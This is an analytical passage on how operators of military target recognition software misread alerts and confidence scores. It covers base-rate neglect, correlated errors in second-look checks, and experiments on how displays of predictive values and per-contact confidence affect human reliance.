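A better second look can raise the predictive value far more than a stricter threshold can. In Cazares' cargo example, the first machine raises 590 alarms, of which 90 (15%) are real. Only these items, about 6% of the cargo, go through a second, more expensive machine. It confirms 88 of the 90 threats and wrongly confirms 25 of the 500 harmless items, so 78% of its 113 alarms are real.

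The second machine is only slightly better than the first. It catches 98% of threats, compared with 90% for the first, and both have a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it screened all 10,100 items alone, it would raise about 98 real alarms and 500 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be real. Nearly all of the improvement comes from screening only the items the first machine flagged, because 15% of those contain a threat, compared with 1% of the whole cargo.

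A second stage can't recover threats that the first one misses. Of 100 threats, the first machine misses 10 and the second wrongly clears two of the rest, so the pair catches 88. The first threshold should therefore be loose, because a false alert at that stage only leads to a second look, while a missed threat goes onto the aircraft.

### The operator's look as a second detector

An analyst who examines an alert is also a detector, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose analysts confirm 80% of the hostile contacts they examine and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. They would confirm 36 of the 45 real alerts in the running example and about 20 of the 199 false ones, raising the share of alerts that are real from 18% before review to 64% among those confirmed. Real analysts' rates shift with what they expect to see.

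The table shows the result at both thresholds, and after a further independent look with the same rates.

| | Strict threshold | Ordinary threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 30 real, 50 false (38%) | 45 real, 199 false (18%) |
| After one look | 24 real, 5 false (83%) | 36 real, 20 false (64%) |
| After two looks | 19 real, 0.5 false (97%) | 29 real, 2 false (94%) |

A commander who needed 95% would reach it only with the strict threshold and two looks, which would find 19 of the 50 hostile vehicles. The other combinations fall short, though at 94% one more piece of good evidence would settle most cases.

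A looser threshold also gives analysts more alerts to check. If a proper second look takes ten minutes, the 80 alerts at the strict threshold need 13 hours of work and the 244 at the ordinary one need 41. A unit that loosens the threshold without adding analysts has about three minutes for each alert. In Gaza, according to The Washington Post, vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Analysts who hurry probably confirm more false alerts, so a looser threshold can lower the predictive value both by adding weaker alerts and by shortening the second look at all of them.

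### When both detectors make the same mistake

The jump from 18% to 64% assumes that the analyst wrongly confirms 10% of the machine's false alarms. But that 10% probably comes from a test with ordinary harmless vehicles, while the false alarms are the 199 out of 9,950 harmless contacts that look most like targets to the software. A long flatbed carrying pipe may trigger an alert and then fool the analyst for the same reason.

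If the analyst mistakenly confirms 40% of the machine's false alarms, about 80 of the 199 remain, along with the same 36 real alerts, so only 31% of the confirmed alerts are real. The likelihood ratio of the second look drops from 8 to 2, even though the analyst is as accurate as before on everyday traffic, because the analyst's errors are correlated with the machine's. The relevant measure is how often analysts confirm the machine's own false alarms, and a tester has to collect those false alarms to measure it.

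The software and the second check are most likely to make the same errors when they use the same evidence. An analyst who looks at the same still image as the software is unlikely to notice what the image leaves out. Watching the vehicle for an hour can reveal that it stops at farms. A radar return, a radio signal or a report from someone on the ground can also be wrong, but for different reasons from a camera. RUSI recommends confirming an identification through other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the software's certainty is near 100%. That exception is risky when the certainty comes from an uncorrected score. Phone signals also do little to confirm a score that the software built from phone records.

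The extreme case is counting one piece of evidence twice. An operator sees "tank, 95%" beside a shape that looks like a tank and feels doubly sure, even though the software produced the 95% from that same shape. Multiplying the alert's likelihood ratio of 45 by the look's ratio of 8 is correct only if the look adds new information. If the analyst always agrees with the box, the look's ratio is 1 and the predictive value stays at 18%, even if more analysts sign off the same way.

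A check can also be accurate without testing the right thing. According to The Washington Post, Israeli soldiers obtained photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but a match shows only that the man in the house is the man in the database, not that he belongs in the database. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

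The same investigation reported that a rule had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, but that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war and at certain times required only that the target was male. In the running example, 18% of alerts are real with no confirmation. Of the alerts that remain after one independent confirmation, 64% are real, and after two, 94% are. The army told the newspaper that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

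Duplicate evidence becomes hard to spot once it enters a report. Former officials told the newspaper that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew. Suppose an alert leads an analyst to write that a house belongs to a militant, and a second analyst later cites that note as support for the alert. The commander would see two sources when there is only one. If analysts recorded the sensor, person or program each finding originally came from, the commander could count that source once.

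## How operators read scores and alerts

A second look catches false alerts only if the person doing it gives the first alert the right weight. Experiments on how people do this seem to conflict. People who read a stated percentage tend to believe an alert far too much, while people who have worked with an unreliable alarm for an hour often respond late or not at all. Much of the difference comes from how common targets were in each experiment.

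### The Harvard question

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians at four Harvard teaching hospitals how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, the test comes out positive for 5% of healthy people, and the doctor knows nothing else about the person. Assuming the test catches every case, 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the group got it right, and the most common answer was 95%, according to Mike and Hazzan's *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022).

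The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained errors like this as base-rate neglect. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is treats sick and healthy people as equally common, expects 100 true positives for every five false ones, and arrives at 100 in 105, or about 95%. A form of the inverse error leads to the same answer. Someone may reason that because the test is wrong about 5% of healthy people, 95% of positive results must be right, which mistakes the correct-rejection rate for the predictive value. An answer of 95% to the Harvard question therefore doesn't show which error a person made.

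Other researchers blame neglect of the false-alarm rate. They argue that people notice how well the evidence fits their suspicion but give little thought to how often the same evidence appears when the suspicion is wrong.

Asking about two detectors helps distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the answers two of these mistakes would produce for the running example and for a worse detector with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 20%.

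| Way of reasoning | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 18% | 2% |
| Ignoring prevalence | 98% | 82% |
| Taking the hit rate for the answer | 90% | 90% |

An operator who gives the same answer for both detectors is neglecting the false-alarm rate, whether or not the answer came from the hit rate. An operator who ignores only prevalence will lower the answer for the worse detector, but not nearly enough. If the display showed prevalence, an operator who had forgotten it might use it, but one who takes the hit rate as the answer would not know how to use it. People probably make all of these mistakes, and the same person may make different ones on different problems.

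The question itself is also open to objection, because doctors rarely test people at random. A doctor might reasonably assume that a patient who had the test also had symptoms. If one in ten such patients had the disease, the right answer would be 69%, and it would reach 95% only if about half of them had it. Later experimenters removed this ambiguity by stating that the people tested were chosen by lottery. An operator may similarly assume that nobody would point a sensor at a place without good reason.

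### People who build classifiers

Mike and Hazzan gave a version of the same problem to people taking introductory machine learning courses. Software detects every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of the photos of other animals, and one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. They asked how likely a flagged photo is to show a lion.

The 98 people in the first round included undergraduates in computer science, electrical engineering and data science, high-school computer science teachers, and researchers in the social sciences and digital humanities. Of these, 39% chose the right answer, about 2%, and 32% chose 95%. They did better than the Harvard doctors, but they could pick from a list of answers. More than half of those who got it right explained their answer with Bayes' rule. In a second round, 50% of 153 people answered the lion question correctly, and 58% correctly answered a version with counts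 instead of percentages.

The participants were learning to build and judge classifiers, and they had the prevalence, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in one short paragraph. An operator looking at "tank, 95%" has none of those numbers. The study is therefore good evidence that technical training doesn't remove the error, but weaker evidence about the size of the error in the field, because none of the participants had used the lion detector.

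### When the software has the wrong mix too

A network can learn the wrong prevalence from its training images, and its user can also misjudge the prevalence. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested both errors together in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They asked 46 British adults with little medical knowledge to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI tool's advice and could then change their answer.

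Each participant used two tools, for 60 patients each. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each tool to show participants, so both were right half the time and differed only in their pattern of errors.

Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed tool raised them by more than half. Over the 60 patients, participants using the skewed tool also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing its advice.

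However, they didn't trust the skewed tool. When a participant was wrong and the tool was right, the participant switched 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool and 12% with the skewed one. When the participant was right and the tool was wrong, they switched 42% of the time with the balanced tool and 25% with the skewed one. When the skewed tool disagreed with them, participants were about twice as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

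Analysts using software trained mostly on pictures of tanks might likewise dismiss most of its reports and still call more trucks tanks than they would have alone. The experiment was small, though, and the analysis of disease choices was exploratory. Dengue was also far from rare among the patients shown, whatever the instructions said, so choosing it more often was not necessarily a mistake for those patients. Von Felten and colleagues also asked participants for probabilities but left those answers out of the paper.

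### Alarms that cry wolf

People learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had people do a tracking task while watching for warnings, with bonuses and penalties for tracking accuracy and response speed. They varied the share of warnings that were real. People responded fast when most warnings were real, and most responses were slow when few were. At intermediate shares, responses tended to be either fast or slow, with few of middling speed.

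Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer. The same reasoning applies to an operator with other work to do. When 18% of alerts are real, stopping that work for every alert is worthwhile only if missing a real target is more than about 5.4 times as bad as an interruption.

The habit becomes dangerous when prevalence changes. A crew that has spent a month in a sector where one alert in 50 was real will have learned to finish what it is doing before responding to an alert. If an attack begins and nine alerts in ten are real, the crew will respond slowly until it notices the change.

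Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that extra false alerts can be worth having. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, as if flying, while a small display warned of aircraft on a collision course. The warning system missed ten conflicts and raised ten false alerts in one experiment. In another, with a lower threshold, it missed four and raised 16. The pilots complied less readily with the second system but kept the cursor on target better, probably because they could ignore the traffic display when there was no alert. But half of the aircraft were on a collision course, and 72% of the second system's alerts were real. A system with only 18% real alerts interrupts its user far more often for each threat it finds.

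### Responding in proportion

Groups of people often respond to about the same share of alarms as are real, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't check whether an alert is real. If 70% of alerts are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, acting on every alert is right 70% of the time, while acting on a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time. In the running example, an operator who matched would act on about 45 of the 244 alerts, and only eight of those would be real if the operator picked them at random.

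The group average can also hide what individuals do. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 university students controlled a simulated surveillance drone, keeping a drifting circle centred while an automated aid reported whether any of four photos showed a person. To check the photos themselves, they had to leave the tracking task. The aid's alerts were right 70% of the time, and its reports of "safe" 84% of the time. Nobody told the students these rates, but they saw their results after each of 100 trials.

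In the first 25 trials, the students acted on 29% of alerts without looking at the photos. In the last 25 they did so for 54%, and the average had been moving towards 70%. By the end, about half of 31 of the 41 students accepted more than 90% of alerts unchecked, and the rest of the 31 accepted fewer than 10% unchecked. The second group could include students who looked at the photos every time, so its members were not necessarily ignoring the alerts.

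When a commander hears that a unit verifies half of its alerts, some of its analysts may be verifying everything and others nothing. In the experiment, the students' tracking scores rose as they checked less, and their threat-detection scores stayed about the same, so they had good reason to keep checking less. A wrong acceptance lost them at most five points.

False alerts also affect how people respond when there is no alert. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 undergraduates to find the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. They measured compliance by how much a red cue lowered a student's threshold for reporting a target, and reliance by how much a green cue raised it. For two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but showed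 no reliance when only 75% were.

An operator worn down by false alerts might therefore start searching the areas where the software reported nothing. In the running example, those areas contain 9,756 contacts, five of which are hostile vehicles.

### Looking for something rare

People who search for targets by eye require more evidence before reporting one when targets are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer at a prevalence of 50% should report a target whenever the evidence favours it at all. At 0.5%, the evidence must be at least 199 times as likely if the contact is a target as if it is harmless. Real observers raise their threshold by less than this, which engineering psychologists call "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the threshold. If an analyst in the running example requires a ratio of only 20, they will report a contact that just meets this threshold,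 even though it has about a 9% chance of being hostile.

The same shift makes people miss more targets. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 images did.

Such misses would also distort a prevalence estimate based on a random sample. An analyst who missed 30% of the targets would find three or four of the five hostile vehicles expected among 1,000 contacts and so underestimate the prevalence. Misses are less of a problem in the second look at alerts, because hostile vehicles are much more common there. People are most likely to overlook a target among contacts without alerts.

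In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people make at least 800 quick judgments each, with and without an automated aid, and with targets either as common as non-targets or rarer. The aid made people better at telling targets from non-targets but less efficient overall, and their performance depended heavily on which display they saw first.

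### Ignoring confident software

Other recent experiments find under-trust rather than over-trust. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. An AI's verdict appeared beside each account on a sliding scale that showed its confidence. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its accuracy at 54% for one group and 89% for the other.

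The higher the AI's confidence that someone was lying, the further people's own verdicts moved from the AI's. On a 100-point scale, their ratings were about 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when it judged someone to be lying, but only about five points closer to "lying" when it judged someone truthful. People who used the accurate AI did worse than the AI alone. Given one lie and one true account at random, the AI would have rated the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time, and those people 76%.

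Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a person who stays near the middle of the scale is further from an extreme verdict than from a moderate one. That doesn't explain why the gap grew with confidence for accusations of lying but not for findings of truth. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and dislike accusing anyone. "Hostile" is also an accusation, but a soldier who wrongly dismisses it may die, so soldiers could be less reluctant to accept it, or could lean toward accepting it.

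Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found similar under-use among people checking facts online. Their AI gave a calibrated probability that a statement was true. When that probability was close to 0 or 100%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. The main cause was too much trust in their own judgment rather than too little trust in the AI. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still overruled it.

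The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study made the same mistake with the coloured cues. Even the groups with the best cues separated targets from other images less well than the cues alone would have.

### When each pattern is likely

An operator may see a score of 95% from software calibrated on a balanced set and, out of caution, treat it as 80%. If half of the contacts are hostile, the correct probability is 95%, and a psychologist would record under-use of good advice. If only 0.5% are hostile, the correct probability is about 9%, and the operator's estimate is about nine times the correct figure.

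Differences in prevalence account for much of the disagreement. Half of the images in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment contained a target, as did about a third of Schuler and Yang's trials, and half of Loconte and colleagues' accounts were lies. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' study was calibrated for the statements people saw. In these settings it was reasonable to believe a high score. It was not reasonable for the doctors and the machine-learning students, who faced a prevalence of one in 1,000. So a finding that people under-use AI advice is not a reason to make operators trust a target recognition score more, unless the score has been corrected for prevalence.

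Operators seeing a confidence percentage for the first time tend to take it at face value because they have only the number to go on. After seeing the outcomes of a hundred alerts, they have a rough sense of how often alerts are real and can respond sensibly without calculating a probability.

Experience doesn't always correct a misread score, however. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people a problem on which most of them at first neglected the base rate, then showed them the outcome of each round. According to an earlier draft of the paper, they learned slowly and only in part over 200 rounds. A comparison group also saw outcomes, but its version of the task did not invite the mistake. Learning was slow because a wrong model of the problem makes people confident in their first answer, so they pay less attention to evidence against it. If operators behave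 the same way, one who starts out thinking that "95%" means a 95% chance of hostility could take longer to learn the true chance than one who has never seen a percentage.

Feedback is also poorer in combat than in a laboratory. An analyst may never find out whether the vehicle in the picture was hostile, and feedback is especially scarce for contacts that nobody pursued.

One unit can therefore contain both patterns. The analysts who handle every alert are the most likely to stop responding, like the troops who disconnected Project Maven's early software. A commander who reads "95%" in a report without having seen the other alerts may, like the Harvard doctors, mistake it for the probability that the detection is correct.

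### What soldiers have done in experiments

Apart from the doctors and the student pilots, the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The experiments with military participants addressed different questions.

The largest study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants saw aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The cadets changed theirs about half as often as the public. They did so 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The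 public's rate was nearly the same in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. Skill may explain part of the difference. In practice rounds without an adviser, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, so the cadets had better reason to stick with their first answers. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. "Confidence" in this study meant a sentence about testing that applied to every aircraft, rather than a score for the aircraft on the screen, and the cadets had not yet served as officers.

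Soldiers can benefit from knowing what an alert means. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers looked for human figures in a virtual battlefield, by day and by night, with software that highlighted some of them. The software was more likely to highlight hostile figures in some conditions and friendly figures in others. It helped the soldiers detect targets. Justin Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher who worked on such systems, told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew which figures the software was more likely to highlight were more likely to identify targets accordingly.

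This reasoning is sound if operators don't take it too far. Where one figure in 200 is hostile, a highlight that doubles the odds raises the chance only to about 1%.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) examined soldiers' decisions to engage friendly or enemy targets under time pressure. Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their view and using an identification aid whose reliability varied.

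None of these studies tested whether a soldier working where hostile contacts are rare reads "95%" beside a contact as a 95% chance that it is hostile. The evidence that operators will misread the number comes from studies of doctors, students and the public. It is fairly strong evidence about people new to a system, since even doctors misjudged a test result of the kind they deal with at work, but it is weak evidence about an analyst in the sixth month of a deployment.

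## Choosing what the display shows

An operator who is new to a system has little to go on except the screen, so the label beside an alert is likely to shape early decisions. Designers can do more than show or hide a confidence score. Suppose a contact in the running example scores 0.95, the supplier calibrated the scores on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts, and 0.5% of contacts in the area are hostile. The table gives seven labels a designer could put beside this contact's alert.

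| Type of information | What the operator would read |
|---|---|
| Raw score | "Hostile, 95%" |
| Score corrected for prevalence | "9% chance that this contact is hostile" |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | "Alerts on 90% of hostile contacts, stays silent on 98% of harmless ones" |
| Overall accuracy | "Classifies 98% of contacts correctly" |
| Predictive values | "18% of alerts are hostile; 99.95% of contacts without an alert are harmless" |
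| Prevalence | "0.5% of contacts here are hostile" |
| Natural frequencies | "Of 10,000 contacts, 50 are hostile. The software alerts on 45 of them and on 199 harmless ones" |

All seven come from the same software in the same place, but a reader could conclude anything from "almost certainly hostile" to "almost certainly harmless".

The raw score doesn't depend on an estimate of prevalence, so it doesn't go out of date when the traffic changes. It also puts the contacts within one area in the right order. A designer could keep both advantages by sorting alerts by raw score and leaving off the percentage.

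The corrected score estimates the chance that this particular contact is hostile. Calculating it requires very accurate calibration at the top of the scale and a prevalence estimate, which may be wrong by a factor of two or three. The corrected score also differs from the predictive value, which is an average over all 244 alerts. A contact with a 9% chance of being hostile is a weaker case than the average alert, at 18%, but an operator who sees both numbers without an explanation may think the software is broken.

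Suppliers usually have the hit rate and correct-rejection rate from their own tests. Overall accuracy is the shortest label, but when nearly all contacts are harmless, a figure of 98% almost entirely reflects how well the system classifies those contacts.

Engineers have long argued for predictive values. In the US Air Force thesis *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, Kerns (2007) pointed out that the usual curves for comparing recognition algorithms give only the probability of a label given the true target type. Kerns called the reverse, the probability of the true type given the label, "more useful to the user", and built a spreadsheet that let users change the assumed prevalence and see how the results changed.

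Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, explained the difference by how specific and how direct each figure is. Predictive values are specific because each applies only to alerts or only to silence, while overall accuracy combines the two. They are also direct, meaning that a person can act on them without knowing anything else. Hit and correct-rejection rates are specific but not direct, because they are of little use without the prevalence.

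### The Michigan drone experiment

Du and colleagues tested these ideas on 60 university students, using the same simulated drone task as Schuler and Yang. Students had to stop tracking the drifting circle to check the photographs for a person. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and switching between the two screens took half a second. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it found a person and otherwise stayed silent. Tracking earned up to ten points per trial and detection up to five, with fewer points for a slow report and none for a wrong answer.

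A threat appeared in 15 of every 50 trials, a prevalence of 30%. Each student did 50 trials with each of two detectors. The worse one caught 13 of the 15 threats and raised 11 false alerts, so its positive predictive value was 54%. The better one caught 14 and raised four false alerts, which gave it a positive predictive value of 78%.

One group of students saw the two predictive values, another saw the overall share of correct responses, and a third saw the hit and correct-rejection rates. Before starting, each student learned how to calculate the figures for their group and practised until they got an example right. The figures stayed on the screen during the task. Students found out after every trial whether they had been correct, but nobody told them the prevalence.

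| Detector | Figures shown | Left silence unchecked | Accepted alerts unchecked | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Predictive values: 54% for alerts, 92% for silence | 84% | 18% | 11.0 |
| Worse | Overall: 74% | 47% | 32% | 10.6 |
| Worse | Hit rate 87%, correct-rejection rate 69% | 38% | 33% | 9.9 |
| Better | Predictive values: 78% for alerts, 97% for silence | 91% | 48% | 12.2 |
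| Better | Overall: 90% | 80% | 58% | 12.2 |
| Better | Hit rate 93%, correct-rejection rate 89% | 60% | 55% | 11.4 |

Students who saw predictive values were significantly more likely than either other group to skip checking when the detector gave no alert. They also scored about one point more per trial than students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates. The entire gain came from the tracking task, because they spent less time looking at photographs when the detector had found nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted alerts without checking, how accurately or quickly they detected threats, or how much they said they trusted the detector.

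The reliance figures suggest that the other two groups misread the numbers on their screens. When the worse detector stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time, but a student who saw "correct-rejection rate 69%" might have thought its silence was right only 69% of the time. This is the inverse error applied to silence instead of to alerts. For both detectors, the students' reliance was in the same order as the figures they saw, although Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

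Every group in the experiment saw some figures, so it can't show that predictive values are better than showing nothing. Participants who saw overall accuracy also had about the same total score as those who saw predictive values, but that result probably would not hold at a lower prevalence. At a prevalence of 30%, the better detector's overall accuracy of 90% was close to both of its predictive values. If 0.5% of trials contained a threat, its overall accuracy would still be 89%, but only 4% of its alerts would be real.

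Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help more when targets are rarer, since the detector would be silent most of the time and people could safely rely on that silence. That is a reasonable extrapolation for silence, but the experiment provides little basis for predicting how people would respond to alerts with a predictive value of 18%, because it found no significant effect for alerts even at 54% and 78%.

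### Why compliance should not equal the predictive value

Du and colleagues judged the students' behaviour against an unsound benchmark. They called predictive values the "gold standard", meaning that if 78% of alerts are real, people should accept 78% of them unchecked. They concluded that the students checked far too many alerts, and attributed this partly to the tracking task, which students had described as boring.

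The students could not tell which 78% of the alerts were real. Every alert looked the same and earned the same points, so the best response to one was the best response to all.

Suppose a student who reports a threat without checking does so after one second and earns 4.5 points if the threat is real. A student who checks first loses one tracking point and reports after three seconds, which lowers the reward to 3.5 points. The table gives the average points per trial under each policy.

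| Situation | Report without checking | Do nothing | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the worse detector (54% real) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Alert from the better detector (78% real) | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Silence from the worse detector (92% clear) | 0.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Silence from the better detector (97% clear) | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

On these assumptions, the best plan is to check every alert from the worse detector, accept every alert from the better one, and never check when a detector is silent. The right compliance rates would be 0% for the worse detector and 100% for the better one, not 54% and 78%. A student who accepted 78% of the better detector's alerts at random and ignored the rest would average 3.0 points instead of 3.5. Changing the penalty for a check changes which policy is best, but a compliance rate between 0% and 100% can be best only when two policies tie exactly.

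Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, also argue that operators who cannot check an alarm would respond to all alarms or to none if they weighed the expected gains and losses. Du and colleagues treated probability matching, which is a habit people have, as a standard for how people should respond.

Their main finding holds after the correction. If the best plan is never to check when the detector is silent, the students who saw predictive values still came closest to it, with 84% and 91%. But the conclusion about alerts changes. Their compliance of 18% with the worse detector was probably nearly right, and compliance was much too low only with the better one.

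In the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) proposed a benchmark that accounts for the operator's chance to check an alarm. In a separate experiment, people's behaviour moved towards the benchmark's optimum as they gained experience, though Schuler says the benchmark still needs empirical validation.

In the running example, the cost rule makes any contact with more than a 1% chance of being hostile worth a closer look, while striking requires a 95% chance. An operator with enough time should therefore check all 244 alerts and strike none of them based on the alert alone. A manager who expected operators to accept 18% of alerts because 18% are real would be asking them to guess which ones.

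### Combat identification aids, drones and sonar

Du and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, several of them with military tasks. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked 24 people to tell friends from enemies in a simulation, using an aid modelled on a rifle-mounted device that queries transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. When the aid identified a soldier as friendly, it was always right. When it got no reply, it displayed "unknown", and the soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The experimenters told half of the participants the predictive value of the "unknown" response, which improved their trust in the aid and their reliance on it. The result is encouraging but far from secure, because each half had only 12 people.

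In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four displays of the predictive value. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, and either combined it with the aid's identification or placed it separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, with the combined displays and with the mesh. This suggests putting the predictive value on the box around the contact rather than in a status bar at the edge of the screen.

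Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and McCarley (2017) found no such gain with sonar. Participants looked at simulated sonar returns, and rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to make them any better overall at distinguishing targets from noise.

Telling people a system's hit rate has worked poorly elsewhere too. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told people that a monitoring system caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults. They showed no sign of benefiting compared with participants in an earlier study who had no such information.

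The evidence from drones is weaker than Du and colleagues suggest. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Du and colleagues cite the study as showing that information about accuracy improved people's strategy and performance. But according to the original abstract, when one drone was inaccurate and participants received performance information, participants were less accurate, checked more often and for longer, and rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those three were always right.

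Shaw (2022) reports the experiment more fully in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, the final report on the research grant. There were 161 students, and the inaccurate drone was right 70% of the time. Informed students matched their trust to each drone better than uninformed students, who trusted all four about equally. The informed students were only slightly more accurate, and Shaw concluded that the information had not improved performance. They also got feedback after each answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the figures from that of the feedback.

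A unit that runs several sensors should expect some of this spillover. If the display shows that 18% of one drone's alerts are real, operators may also start to doubt a better sensor used alongside it. Giving each sensor its own figure seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

### A confidence figure for each contact

The experiments so far mostly used one figure for the whole system. Many target recognition displays show a different figure for each contact. This ought to help operators more, because they could concentrate on the doubtful cases.

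In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. When the software was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. The two effects cancelled out, so they did no better overall than students without the labels. They also took longer when the software was only somewhat confident.

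A confidence figure can improve a decision only if it sometimes changes what the person ought to do. With two vehicles to choose from, advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the student has better evidence, so the best action was the same under both labels. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used software that diagnosed ice on an aircraft, and its low-confidence advice was right on only 25% of trials. Rejecting that advice was usually correct, and pilots who saw the confidence figures did follow wrong advice less often. Some always rejected low-confidence advice, including the quarter of it that was right.

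In the running example, the confidence figure would rarely change the action. Even a contact scoring 0.999 has only an 83% chance of being hostile, which is too low for a strike, and a contact scoring 0.80 has a 2% chance, which is enough for a closer look. Analysts can still use the corrected score to decide which contacts to examine first, which helps because checking all 244 alerts properly would take 41 hours. Within one area, a sorted list gives them the same order without a percentage to interpret, but a list covering several areas needs the corrected scores.

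Other experiments also found little benefit from confidence figures. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and gave the software's certainty as a rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1. None of these formats helped people use the software better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 100 people solved visual puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who also saw the AI's probabilities for each answer got 60.5% right. Those who saw other kinds of support got between 53.5% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

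In the puzzle study, people rated the probabilities as clearer than the AI's explanations, even though the probabilities did not make them significantly more accurate. Designers often choose between displays by asking users which one they like, and this result is a good reason to measure users' accuracy too. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, likewise found that satisfaction with a display doesn't necessarily go with better awareness of the situation.

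*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested a per-contact display with 36 US soldiers in virtual reality. The soldiers judged whether a figure walking towards them was a friend or an enemy from its camouflage, which mixed the two sides' patterns to varying degrees. A box surrounded the figure, and in some blocks of trials a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the software's changing estimate of the threat, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy".

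The analysis of 29 of the soldiers found little evidence that either display reduced errors, but the displays did change how cautious the soldiers were. With the box alone and the clearest camouflage, soldiers tended to call a figure an enemy only when they were fairly sure, and an estimated 18% of their "enemy" calls on distant figures were wrong. With the dots, the estimate was 33%. Both estimates have wide ranges that overlap, but a higher rate with the dots would be worrying because wrong "enemy" calls can get friendly soldiers killed. Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the software more when they couldn't see well.

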